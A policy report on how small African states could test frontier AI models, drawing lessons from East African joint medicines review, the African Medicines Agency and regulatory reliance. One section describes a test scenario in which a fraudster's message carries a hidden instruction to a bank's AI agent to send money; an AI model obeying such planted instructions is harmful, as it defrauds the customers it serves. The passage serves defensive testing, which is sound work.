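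Richer members couldn't easily have done this work without Kenya. But Kenya seems to have very few testers. Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie contributed to both exercises and are also among the nine people who wrote Ireri and colleagues' paper. If two or three such people left for jobs in banking, Kenya might struggle to take part in the next exercise.

Kenya's regulators also can't do much with the scores. Vij and colleagues don't say which of their two models got which result, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs at all. Both exercises were mainly meant to work out how to test. The models have since fallen well behind the frontier, but the lessons about translation and reviewers should still hold.

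### Sudden disasters and slow harms

Ireri and colleagues argue that tests designed for rich countries can miss ways that AI could cause disaster in African countries. They define a severe risk as one in which frontier AI leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to economic losses of 5% of a country's GDP. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within a few weeks also count.

The threshold is a percentage of annual output because the same loss is a larger share of a smaller economy. Anthropic and OpenAI have set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the UK's annual output but around 150% of Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

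That is a sensible correction for small countries, but it isn't always stricter. California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion, so a $3 billion loss in Kenya would be large enough to count as catastrophic under that law but not under Ireri and colleagues' definition.

Their taxonomy then divides the cause of harm into the hazard, which is the source of danger, the vulnerability, which is the weakness that lets it through, and the exposure, which is where the two meet. In the Nairobi blackout, the hazard is an attacker with a capable model, the vulnerability might be outdated control software, and the exposure includes every hospital on the grid. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so an attack could do more damage there than in London, although clinics used to power cuts may cope with them better.

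To fall into the category, the harm must also be sudden, and it must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI. The last condition will often be hard to show, because a criminal who used a model might otherwise have hired a hacker.

Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, is more concerned about slow harms. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still hurt people once a bank or a ministry uses it. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. Another example comes from a UN scientific panel, which highlighted machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

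Orembo, like Ireri and colleagues, faults existing tests for ignoring African conditions, but most of Orembo's examples don't meet Ireri and colleagues' definition. Suppose lending software wrongly rejects 200,000 Kenyan traders, costing each of them $300 a year. The total of $60 million a year is a serious harm to many poor people, but it is less than 1% of the $6.5 billion threshold, and it isn't sudden. Ireri and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they think slow harms need different methods.

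A small regulator should probably start with the slow harms, because some are already happening and testing for them rarely needs special access. Local tests can also reveal weaknesses that matter for the worst cases. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally refuse harmful requests less often in African languages than in English.

Ireri and colleagues themselves give a reason not to duplicate every foreign test. They concluded that Africa doesn't face its own kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because training works the same way everywhere. African conditions may still expose failures that a test elsewhere missed. An African tester could therefore start with foreign misalignment tests and spend most of the effort on adapting them to African conditions.

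### Testing on a small budget

Much of what Ireri and colleagues suggest costs little. Before testing a model, researchers can use desk research and public data to study similar past events, such as infrastructure failures, and adjust for what AI would change. They can also split an expert survey in two. AI specialists, possibly abroad, estimate what a model can do, while local doctors, engineers and conflict analysts estimate what would happen if someone used those capabilities in their country.

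UK AISI offers a free testing tool called Inspect, which runs a set of tasks and records the results. Testers can sort the easy cases with a small, cheap model and use an expensive one only for the rest. They can also compress open-weight models to run on ordinary hardware.

Ireri and colleagues say that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, but at their minimum price of $10 per million, that many tokens would cost $500. A government can afford either amount. A university researcher may not be able to, so Ireri and colleagues suggest grants from developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This would be awkward for anyone who tests those companies' models. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions forbid payments that depend on the findings, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may still be tempted to judge the model leniently.

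### One test a small regulator can run, and one it can't

A small regulator seems suited to testing how models handle local languages, local misuse and the products already in use, but not to testing for dangerous capabilities when that requires privileged access.

Suppose a Kenyan bank's app has an AI agent that can read a customer's messages and send money. A fraudster could send the customer a message with a hidden instruction to pay the fraudster. Kenyan testers know what such messages look like in Kiswahili, English and mixtures of the two. The bank can set up a test account with fake money, so testing doesn't require the model developer's agreement.

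The testers might send 300 fraudulent messages and set the pass mark at zero payments. Reading the result takes a little arithmetic. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is:

(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. After 300 clean attempts, the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That may not be good enough for a bank whose customers receive thousands of messages like the ones tested, and 3,000 clean attempts would lower the limit to 0.1%. The testers wouldn't have to read 3,000 transcripts, because a program can check whether any money left the account.

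If the agent fails, the central bank can tell the bank to switch it off. A small team can therefore do every step of this evaluation, including the final decision.

The Nairobi blackout is much harder to test. Kenyan engineers are the best people to describe the threat, since they know which software runs the substations and who could reach it. But the testers would need a replica of that software that they can attack safely, and people who know how to hack industrial equipment. They would also need a version of the model without safeguards, preferably before release. If the developer refuses to provide one, the test mostly measures how good the safeguards are.

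The result would also be difficult to act on. Kenya can't stop a company in San Francisco from releasing a model, although a warning could give it time to fix its substations before the release.

The division therefore holds in these two cases, but it depends more on access and staff than on the subject. With an open-weight model, Kenya could handle the access step of the blackout test itself, and would mainly lack the hackers. With a closed model, it could still write the threat description and give it to a foreign institute that has access. Kenya did something similar on a small scale with its ten fraud tasks.

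### Proposals for a regional institute

Kenya can test models in Kiswahili but has no particular reason to test them in Hausa or Amharic, and a separate institute in each of Africa's 54 countries would be far too expensive. Two proposals would pool the testing across countries.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group and then a permanent task force. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the council, which was endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. The working group would advise the council and represent it abroad. The task force would check whether models in use meet its safety standards and study how AI risks could develop in particular countries. One argument for the proposal is that the international network excludes Africa, but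 Kenya is a member.

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute that operates through the African Union. The institute would closely involve civil society groups because they often hear about harms before any official does.

In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) recommend national oversight mechanisms and more cooperation among developing countries, but do not make testing central. They have a point about national bodies, because a regional institute could find a dangerous product but would need a national regulator to take it off the market.

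Neither proposal for a regional body includes a cost estimate. As a rough guess, 20 staff at $60,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. Another $300,000 would buy a good deal of model access and computing, and $500,000 could pay part-time reviewers in 20 or so languages. The total of $2 million is about a fortieth of UK AISI's 2025 budget, or $50,000 for each of Smart Africa's 40 members. It would pay for many tests like the one on the bank's agent, but not for a team that can test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.

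The choice of host affects what the institute could achieve. Smart Africa already has the council, but Wiaterek and colleagues expect that body to focus on growing the AI industry and avoid heavy regulation, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news about a popular product. The African Union represents more countries but probably can't set up a new institution quickly. Wiaterek and colleagues also suggest building on existing research groups, including the ILINA Program, with which Abungu is affiliated. These groups have the researchers but no official authority.

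Funding is the bigger problem. If the money came from member states, a few late payments could stop the testing. The most likely donors seem to be the UK and Canadian governments, which already support some African work on AI safety, including one author's part in Ireri and colleagues' paper. An institute that depended on them could lose its budget after a British or Canadian election.

There is little sign of progress since Wiaterek and colleagues made their proposal in May 2025. In July 2026, Orembo still described a regional institute as a possibility. Waiting for a continental body may be a mistake, since a few countries could start without one. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so the three could share one set of test cases and a few reviewers, as East African regulators already share the work of reviewing medicines.

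## Shared medicines review in East Africa and the African Medicines Agency

East African regulators have shared the work of reviewing medicines since 2015. In a joint assessment, a company submits one application, regulators from several countries assess it together, and each country then decides for itself whether to allow the medicine. This is probably the closest precedent for small AI regulators that want to share their testing, and it has years of published results.

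### Two factory inspectors in Burundi and 92 in Tanzania

A medicines regulator needs reviewers to check a company's evidence that a drug is safe, effective and well made, and inspectors to visit the factory. The joint programme of the East African Community, a regional bloc, has seven regulators, one from each of six countries and a separate one from Zanzibar, which is part of Tanzania.

The inspector numbers below come from *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* by Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues (2025). GMP stands for good manufacturing practice. The other figures come from *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* by Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues (2024).

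| Regulator | Population (millions) | Staff | Reviewers | Factory inspectors | Applications in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 13.1 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| Kenya | 54.9 | 170 | 28 | 31 | 997 |
| Rwanda | 13.2 | 188 | 15 | 12 | 659 |
| South Sudan | 11.3 | 42 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 65.4 | 336 | 45 | 92 | 858 |
| Uganda | 45.7 | 292 | 33 | 37 | 861 |
| Zanzibar | 1.7 | 150 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

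Burundi and Rwanda have almost the same population, but Rwanda's regulator has nearly six times as many staff, so a small country's regulator doesn't have to be tiny. Burundi has two inspectors, so if one goes to India to inspect a factory, only one is left for all other inspections. The larger regulators are stretched too. Kenya's regulator received about 36 applications per reviewer, and every regulator that reviewed applications had a backlog.

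The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national regulators on a four-level maturity scale, based on how well they approve products, inspect factories, test samples and monitor side effects, among other things.

- **Level 1:** some parts of a regulatory system exist.
- **Level 2:** the system is still developing and performs some of the essential functions.
- **Level 3:** the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated.
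- **Level 4:** the system is advanced and keeps improving.

In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves WHO ML3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Tanzania and Rwanda are the only members of the East African programme among the ten. Kenya and Uganda have not reached level 3, although both have more reviewers than Rwanda. A rating like this gives a regulator some reason to trust a neighbour's work, and AI regulators don't seem to have a similar rating.

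### From one application to national approval

The joint assessment has nine steps. The target days come from *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community Joint Assessment Procedure* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the seven regulators.

| Target day | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Submit the application | Company, to Tanzania's regulator |
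| 10 | Check that it is complete | Tanzania |
| 45 | Schedule the review and the factory inspection | Tanzania, with Uganda leading the inspection |
| 65 | Finish the initial review | Two national regulators |
| 90 | Discuss the review and send questions to the company | All seven regulators |
| 270 | Send a recommendation to the secretariat | The joint session |
| 300 | Issue the final recommendation | East African Community secretariat |
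| 360 | Apply in each country where the company wants to sell | Company |
| Within 90 working days | Approve or refuse the medicine | Each national regulator |

A medicine whose review meets every target therefore reaches patients about 16 months after the company first applies. This schedule is optimistic because the company may have to answer up to three rounds of questions, each taking about 180 days. One round takes the review from day 90 to day 270, and three would take it to day 630. A factory inspection can add another 180 days. Other papers give different targets for the regional stage, including 315 and 465 days.

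The regulators divide the work by ability, with the well-resourced ones taking new and complex applications and the others handling companies' replies to questions. One regulator complained that this left the work unequal, though a team of four reviewers would struggle to do half of it.

Factory inspections also serve as training. Each team has two inspectors from experienced regulators and a third from a less experienced one. The programme pairs Burundi with Tanzania, Zanzibar with Kenya, and both Rwanda and South Sudan with Uganda. Of the 37 factories in Mashingia and colleagues' inspection data, 24 received a certificate. Visits took a median of three days or less, but the median scheduling time reached 57 days in 2018, against a target of 14, because seven regulators had to agree on a calendar.

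### Faster reviews and higher standards

*Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) reports that by August 2019 the programme had held ten joint sessions, considered 83 applications and recommended 36 medicines. The median time from application to final joint decision was 372 days, and companies used 170 of those days to answer questions. In 2019 the median was 240 days.

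The later evidence is mixed. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, gives a median of 553 days in 2015 and 259 in 2023. But the inspection paper cites an analysis of 2018 to 2021 in which the median exceeded the 465-day target. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figure of 240 days, which only ran to August and perhaps left out slow applications that were still under review. Joint reviews have probably become faster, but it isn't clear by how much.

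The programme is also small. It reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107 in roughly ten years, while Kenya alone received 997 applications in a single year.

Far more companies used a common application format than used the joint procedure. The regulators adopted the format in 2015, basing it on an international one, and by 2017 companies had used it for more than 3,500 ordinary national applications. Only 49 applications went through the joint procedure in those years. Multinational companies found the new format easy because they already prepared similar documents for other markets, but local companies found it harder.

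Joint reviews also raised standards by requiring proof that a generic drug is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the same amount of medicine into the blood at the same speed. Some national regulators used to waive this proof for certain products. Some companies responded to the joint requirement by applying to less strict national regulators instead.

The weaker agencies gained the most. In 2012 Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar regulated medicines through departments or boards inside their health ministries, and some had no reviewers. Rwanda and Zanzibar have since set up separate agencies. Burundi began registering medicines in 2016 and had registered 216 by 2020. It also trained four pharmacists for joint reviews, but all four left for other jobs.

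### National approvals that ran late

A joint recommendation doesn't allow a company to sell a medicine. *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community* (Dansie, Odoch and Årdal, 2019) explains that the secretariat has no power to approve medicines, so companies must apply and pay again in each country. National regulators were supposed to decide within about three months.

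Most took longer, although the published figures disagree about how much. In 2020 Mashingia and colleagues gave ranges of 60 to 90 days for Tanzania and Zanzibar and 120 to 180 for Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Burundi had registered only two of the medicines, and took between 334 and 912 days. A later analysis by Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure*, found much longer delays. Ngum and colleagues quote its medians, which compare with a target of 116 days:

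| Country | Median days to national approval |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | 515 |
| Uganda | 582 |
| Rwanda | 649 |
| Kenya | 683 |
| Burundi | 965 |

Niyibizi and colleagues instead cite a median of seven months, which is still more than twice the target. Companies cause some of the delay because they can be slow to apply or pay.

The delays undid much of the benefit of joint review. Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines* (2024) that Tanzania took an average of only 93 days in 2021 to review an ordinary generic from scratch. The averages for Tanzania and for joint review don't measure quite the same thing, but a company comparing them would reasonably skip the joint review. Miletic, Adam and colleagues found in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (2023) that many companies did skip it.

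*Evaluation of the effectiveness and efficiency of the East African community joint assessment procedure* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 14 drug companies. Some complained that they had applied for joint review in August 2019 and never received a response from the secretariat. In the meantime they obtained approval in Tanzania, Uganda and Kenya through the normal national route.

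### Why regulators didn't act on the joint result

Some national regulators refused to accept joint recommendations, according to *Can Africa regulate as a continent?*, an In Development essay on the programme. Their reasons aren't public, but mistrust was probably part of it. Experienced regulators sometimes wanted more assurance about newer regulators' work, and they didn't always trust each other. Many newer regulators also preferred to build their own skills rather than rely on a neighbour.

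The recommendations were not legally binding. The health ministers signed a cooperation framework in 2018, but it isn't binding either. The only full recognition agreement in 2020 was Zanzibar's promise to accept Tanzania's decisions.

Joint reviews also faced administrative obstacles. Regulators told Ngum and colleagues that after a joint session they often received only a list of approved products, without the assessment report they needed for their own decision. Agencies didn't count joint reviews as part of their staff's normal work, so staff had to fit the reviews around it. Better file sharing and including joint reviews in staff work plans would have solved both problems.

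Money may have played a part too. Regulators in Kenya and Uganda said all their funding came from fees, so each repeated application brought in income. Fees for inspecting one factory in India add up to about $40,000 across the seven regulators. A single regional application and fee would save companies money, but the regulators would have to agree on how to share the fee.

Approvals were much faster where a regulator had set up a shortcut. In Uganda, if a medicine has passed a joint or WHO review, officials mainly check that the product is the same one that was reviewed. For generics, this took an average of 43 days in 2023, compared with 284 for a full review.

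In southern Africa, companies instead apply to each country before the joint review begins, so nobody has to wait for a new application afterwards (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, 2024). Even so, only 152 of 235 jointly assessed products went on to national registration.

### Roche and the smaller markets

In 2015 the Swiss company Roche applied for joint review of two cancer drugs, bevacizumab and trastuzumab. Both were on WHO's list of essential medicines, and the United States had approved trastuzumab in 1998, but no country in the East African Community had registered either. After the joint review, mainland Tanzania registered both drugs within four months of Roche's application. Before the joint review programme, registration in the region took about two years.

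Roche then registered them only in Kenya and Uganda, choosing not to apply in the smaller markets that the joint recommendation also covered. By 2020, the most widely registered of the jointly reviewed products was cetuximab, another cancer drug, which five regulators had registered. A patient in Burundi could therefore gain nothing from a review even though Burundi's experts had taken part in it.

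### Dependence on donors

The Gates Foundation and the British and American governments gave the programme and its partners almost $25 million between 2012 and 2017. About $9 million of this went directly to East African activities. The member states had planned to pay a growing share, but little of their money arrived.

Donor money also moved slowly. The World Bank paid the secretariat, which then paid for the national regulators' work. The regulators had to meet two sets of requirements, and when payments came late, they postponed joint work or covered the costs themselves. By 2020 the larger regulators were paying for some of their own staff and meetings, but the programme still lacked a reliable income.

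Joint review itself can be cheap. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a cost of $2,768 per joint recommendation in the southern African programme. The East African grants also paid for training, new agencies and computer systems, so dividing the grants by the number of medicines would overstate the cost of joint review.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union wants to do something similar across the continent. Its members adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the treaty took effect in November 2021 after 15 countries had ratified it. The agency is based in Kigali, Rwanda. By October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the AMA Treaty* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest medicines markets, had not ratified it by the end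 of 2025.

The African Medicines Agency assesses medicines and gives non-binding scientific opinions. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *The African Medicines Agency*, present the non-binding status as a way to respect countries' different laws and sovereignty. Darko is the agency's director general, so the paper is not an independent evaluation, but it is fairly open about the problems.

The African Union programme that preceded the African Medicines Agency began a pilot of shared reviews in 2023. Eighteen manufacturers proposed 64 products, and the organisers chose 24 and later removed three. By the end of October 2025 the reviewers had approved 12 products for a continental list, rejected two and deferred seven. Listing took between 194 and 208 days, within the 210-day target.

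Some national approvals then followed quickly. Côte d'Ivoire reportedly approved a product in two working days, Tanzania in 10, Ghana in 21 and Zambia in 28. These are individual examples, not averages, but they show a regulator can act on someone else's assessment within a month.

Other regulators needed extra national steps, and many went back to full reviews because they didn't know what to do after a listing. Ratifying the treaty doesn't solve this by itself, because many countries that have ratified it still haven't passed laws that let their regulators rely on the agency's work.

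In October 2026, the African Medicines Agency inaugurated seven technical committees on subjects including medicines, clinical trials, inspections and laboratories (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). Countries will still make their own decisions.

The African Medicines Agency planned to start with 43 core staff and add 150 more by 2030. Its staff budget for eight months of 2025 was $7.57 million. Members are supposed to contribute, but for now the agency relies heavily on outside money, including €100 million over five years from the EU and the Gates Foundation. It hopes to charge companies for its services later, though they may be reluctant to pay much for an opinion that 34 governments are free to ignore.

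### Binding decisions at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency also relies on experts from national regulators, who assess new medicines together. The big difference is that when its committee recommends a medicine, the European Commission can issue one authorisation that is valid in every EU member state. Malta's regulator, for example, doesn't have to process a separate application from the company.

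Companies must use this central route for many new substances, so they can't take those to a more lenient national regulator instead. Most generics go through other routes, in which one country prepares the assessment and the others can raise objections.

Giaquinto, Grignolo and colleagues argue in *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* (2020) that East African states are bound only by goodwill and that joint decisions should have legal force. They note that the European agency began with a secretariat of 16 people. Their case is strong, since the European system's success clearly did not depend on a large staff.

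Binding decisions, however, can require a state to accept a medicine that its own experts would have refused. EU members had already agreed to share lawmaking in many areas before they accepted binding decisions on medicines. African governments have not agreed to share lawmaking in this way, and a treaty that forced them to accept the agency's decisions would probably have attracted far fewer than 34 ratifications.

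### What carries over to AI

No group of small states seems to have jointly reviewed an AI model to inform national decisions about it. The lessons for AI are therefore inferred from medicines review, and some of these inferences are stronger than others.

The largest difference is that a drug company must hand over its data and answer regulators' questions before it can legally sell its product. An AI developer can usually release its model without permission. If six regulators ask for its safety tests, it can ignore them and keep offering the model.

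Governments could create some of the same pressure through their own spending. Six states might agree that public hospitals, schools and ministries will buy only products built on models that have passed a joint review. This would not affect people who use a chatbot at home, but it would give local suppliers a good reason to ask the developer for documents.

The lack of an application step also helps regulators. Roche could keep its drugs out of Burundi by not applying, but a chatbot is often already available there, so regulators can open an account and start testing it without waiting for the company.

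Another difference is that a drug stays largely the same after approval, while a developer can replace an AI model overnight. If a model changed every four months, it would have been replaced twice by the end of a 259-day review. Medicines do change slightly, such as when a company alters its manufacturing process, and the East African programme left those changes to each national regulator. Doing the same with AI would be a serious mistake, because the regulators would have to repeat their tests together on every new version.

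A tablet is also the same product in Burundi and Kenya, though storage conditions may differ. An AI model can give good advice in English but bad advice in Kirundi, so each country has to do more of its own testing. Joint AI review would save less work than joint medicines review, but countries would still avoid having to design the tests and build the software to run them separately.

Other lessons apply to AI with fewer changes. A common form helped far more drug companies than joint review did, and six AI regulators could agree on their own form within months. Pairing experienced testers with beginners should work just as well for AI, although the beginners may leave even sooner for better-paid jobs.

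Regulatory shopping could be a bigger problem for AI than for medicines, because a drug company that chooses a lenient regulator still has to get its product across the border, while an AI company approved in one state can serve the other five online.

### Six states review one model

Suppose Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda want to know whether clinics can safely use a foreign developer's model to answer patients' questions. The figures in this example are invented.

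| Day | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the model version and set the pass mark | All six |
| 15 | Finish 300 test questions | Kenya and Tanzania |
| 25 | Translate them into local languages | Each state |
| 30 | Run the tests and save the answers | Kenya |
| 45 | Mark the answers | Clinicians in each state |
| 55 | Agree on a report and a recommendation | All six |
| 85 | Decide what clinics may do | Each state |

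If six states each did everything alone and needed 100 working days of staff time, the total would be 600 days. If they shared those 100 days of work and each spent another 15 on translation, marking and meetings, the total would be 190 days, a saving of more than two thirds. South Sudan would also get a test it might never have managed to run on its own.

Suppose the model passes in English and Kiswahili but gives a wrong dose in 8% of its Kirundi answers. The six regulators then recommend that clinics use it in Kirundi only if a nurse checks each answer. Most of the affected clinics are in Burundi, so Burundi's regulator would have the most work, though it may have the smallest staff of the six.

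The developer could refuse to help, but that wouldn't stop this review, because the testers only need ordinary paid access.

The step most likely to fail is the last one, when each state has to turn the recommendation into a decision. This is where the East African medicines programme lost most of its time, and medicines regulators at least had clear legal powers. If each state had an 80% chance of deciding on time, independently of the others, the chance that all six would do so is:

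0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

So even if each regulator were fairly reliable, at least one state would miss the deadline about three times out of four. If the developer replaced the model in the meantime, the late states would be deciding on a version no longer in use.

The states could reduce this risk by agreeing on the consequences before the test. For example, they could require clinics to have a nurse check answers in any language where the score falls below the pass mark. Every regulator should also receive the full report and the saved answers on the day of the recommendation, not just a list of results.

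They could also let a recommendation take effect after 30 days unless the national regulator objected and gave written reasons. Burundi, for example, could still refuse, but a backlog at its regulator would no longer block the recommendation. Each state would first have to put this rule into its own law, which could take years but would only need to happen once.

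## Relying on foreign regulators, in medicines and in AI

A regulator with three officials would rather read the report of a good test than run the test itself. Medicines regulators have based decisions on the work of foreign regulators for decades, and they know fairly precisely when this is safe. AI regulators could copy most of their method, but would have trouble finding foreign reports to rely on.

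### From shared work to recognition

Under WHO's definition of reliance, quoted in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023), a regulator that gives weight to a foreign assessment remains responsible for its own decision, so it is still accountable if a medicine it approved this way turns out to be harmful.

Suppose a company wants to sell a blood pressure tablet in Zambia that the Swiss regulator has already approved. Zambia could share the work of a new assessment with its neighbours, as East African regulators do. It could do an abridged review, in which officials read the Swiss assessment report instead of all the company's data and look closely only at local questions, such as whether the tablet stays stable in a hot warehouse. It could do a verified review, which is quicker still because officials mainly check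 that the tablet is the one the Swiss approved. Or it could recognise the Swiss decision, accepting it without a fresh assessment.

Recognition takes almost no work but requires a great deal of trust, because nobody in Zambia would look at the evidence. It also usually requires a formal agreement. South Africa's regulator formally offers abridged review, verified review and recognition, but it had not concluded any recognition agreements by August 2025, according to Gray's *How Could More Efficient Use of Reliance Improve Access*.

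### How WHO passes a report to a national regulator

Poorer states can rely on WHO as well as on each other. WHO's prequalification programme assesses medicines, vaccines and other health products so that UN agencies and donors know which are safe to buy. About 1,143 products had passed by December 2024, according to *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026).

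A medicine that has passed still needs approval in each country. WHO therefore runs a collaborative registration procedure, which gives national regulators the findings behind its own decision. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes roughly these steps:

1. The company sends the national regulator the same application that WHO assessed, and declares any differences.
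2. The company gives WHO written consent to share its findings with that country.
3. WHO puts its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website. Only named officials who have promised confidentiality can open them.
4. The regulator decides within 90 days, and has another 30 days to tell WHO and the company.

The company has to consent because the full reports contain commercial secrets. WHO (2018) leaves the choice entirely to the manufacturer.

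Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* reports that national registration takes a median of 90 days with the procedure, compared with about two years without it. The two-year figure is an estimate, and companies choose which products go through the procedure, so the real effect may be smaller.

A parallel route covers medicines that strict national or regional regulators have approved. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2026) reports a median registration time of 111 working days for 2025, including the time companies took. The yearly medians since 2021 ranged from 76 to 131. Although 65 countries had signed up by November 2025, the route had produced only 243 registrations.

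Approval that relies on a foreign regulator's review can be very fast. In November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. Both countries had sent experts to join the European Medicines Agency's review of the drug, so the 12 days don't include the work Zambian experts had already done. South Africa also sent experts, but it received a separate national application in March, during the European review, and approved the drug at the end of October.

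### South Africa's backlog

When South Africa set up a new medicines regulator in 2018, the agency inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications. It finished clearing them in December 2022, partly by using abridged reviews. Danks and colleagues compared the abridged reviews with full ones from the same project.

| Median calendar days | Abridged review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine, application to approval | 446 | 619 |
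| New medicine, quality review | 125 | 284 |
| New medicine, clinical review | 230 | 329 |
| Generic, quality review | 122 | 272 |

The paper also gives the 446 days as 466, which hardly changes the result. Part of the time saving came from companies responding faster. They answered questions about a new medicine's quality (what it contains and how it is made) in 34 days after an abridged review, compared with 105 days after a full one, probably because the questions after an abridged review were easier.

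The study has weaknesses. Several of its authors worked for the regulator, and it did not assign applications to the two groups at random. Reviewers said that multinational companies were more likely to supply complete foreign reports. Those companies may also prepare better applications, so reliance may not explain all of the 173-day difference.

More disappointingly, the regulator could rarely use this approach, because only 20% to 30% of applications came with the necessary report. If a quarter of new medicines qualified and each saved 173 days, the average wait across all new medicines would fall by only about 43 days. More than 130 companies gave the regulator letters authorising it to request reports directly from foreign agencies, but it received fewer than five this way.

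Drug companies have similar complaints. *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 42 companies about using European assessments elsewhere. Of these companies, 54% chose getting and handing over unredacted assessment reports as a hurdle, and 44% chose strict interpretations of "product sameness", the requirement that the product is the one the foreign regulator assessed. Most of the authors work for drug companies, so they have an interest in regulators asking for less.

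AstraZeneca ran a pilot in 21 countries in which regulators could rely on a European decision to extend one of its lung cancer drugs to more patients. Thirteen regulators formally joined. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average approval time among those regulators fell from 12 months to 7.7, although two of the 13 still hadn't decided when the paper came out. Oman received the documents without joining and approved the change in a week, so the documents may have mattered more than formally joining. Nigeria joined but took seven months instead of its usual three, because audits at the agency held up every application. Some regulators declined because their law had no provision for reliance, a problem an AI law could avoid with one clause.

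### Objections to reliance

A regulator that waits for a foreign body's decisions is held up when that body is slow. WHO did not prequalify the first mpox vaccine until September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America had begun using it. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo blame the delay on WHO's small permanent staff. They want WHO to take no more than 60 days to validate products that capable national regulators have already approved, instead of assessing them again. An importing state can also limit this risk by accepting decisions from several reference regulators, so that one slow office doesn't hold up everything.

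But Stern and Bourgeois (2024) warn that when a country accepts several regulators, a manufacturer can choose the one with the lowest standards. They also expect such systems to become complicated and inconsistent, and would prefer regulators to work together more closely. An easier precaution is to make companies declare every refusal and withdrawal elsewhere. This is necessary because, as Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo note, the US Food and Drug Administration does not publish this information in the way the European agency does.

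African regulators also rely on the European Medicines Agency far more than it relies on them, and it normally weighs a drug's benefits and risks for Europeans. A drug that is worth its side effects in a Belgian hospital may not be worth them in a clinic that can't monitor patients' livers. The agency has a separate procedure for medicines intended for use outside Europe, which it used for lenacapavir. Experts from the countries concerned can take part, but only 12 new products have received a positive opinion through the procedure in more than two decades. African regulators can also rely on one another, and in February 2025 seven of them signed an agreement to cooperate and do so more.

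The loss of sovereignty is harder to judge. The relying regulator can always formally reject a foreign decision, but without reviewers of its own it has no grounds for doing so. An agency that has a few reviewers may lose them if all they do is compare documents. Stern and Bourgeois add that countries which accept many foreign decisions lose bargaining power when regulators develop international policy.

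The South African reviewers still used their own judgment. In 37 of 50 abridged clinical reviews, the South African label warned more groups of patients against taking the medicine than the foreign label did. One label had 13 extra warnings of this kind. Danks and colleagues treat this mostly as a failure to trust the foreign regulator, and some of the warnings may have been unnecessary. But it shows that a regulator can save months by relying on a foreign regulator's review and still disagree with it. Reviewers also said that reading foreign reports taught newcomers how to assess a medicine and write good questions.

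### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's syrups from India's Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia. Within weeks, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of small children with kidney failure. Syrups collected from the patients contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic chemicals used in antifreeze.

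*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports 82 cases and 66 deaths by early October. The researchers traced 63 of the sick children and compared them with 258 others from the same villages. Of the 63 sick children, 37 had taken one of the suspect syrups, compared with 16 of the 258 others, and the researchers concluded that the syrups had caused the outbreak. A government inquiry later put the deaths at 70 or more.

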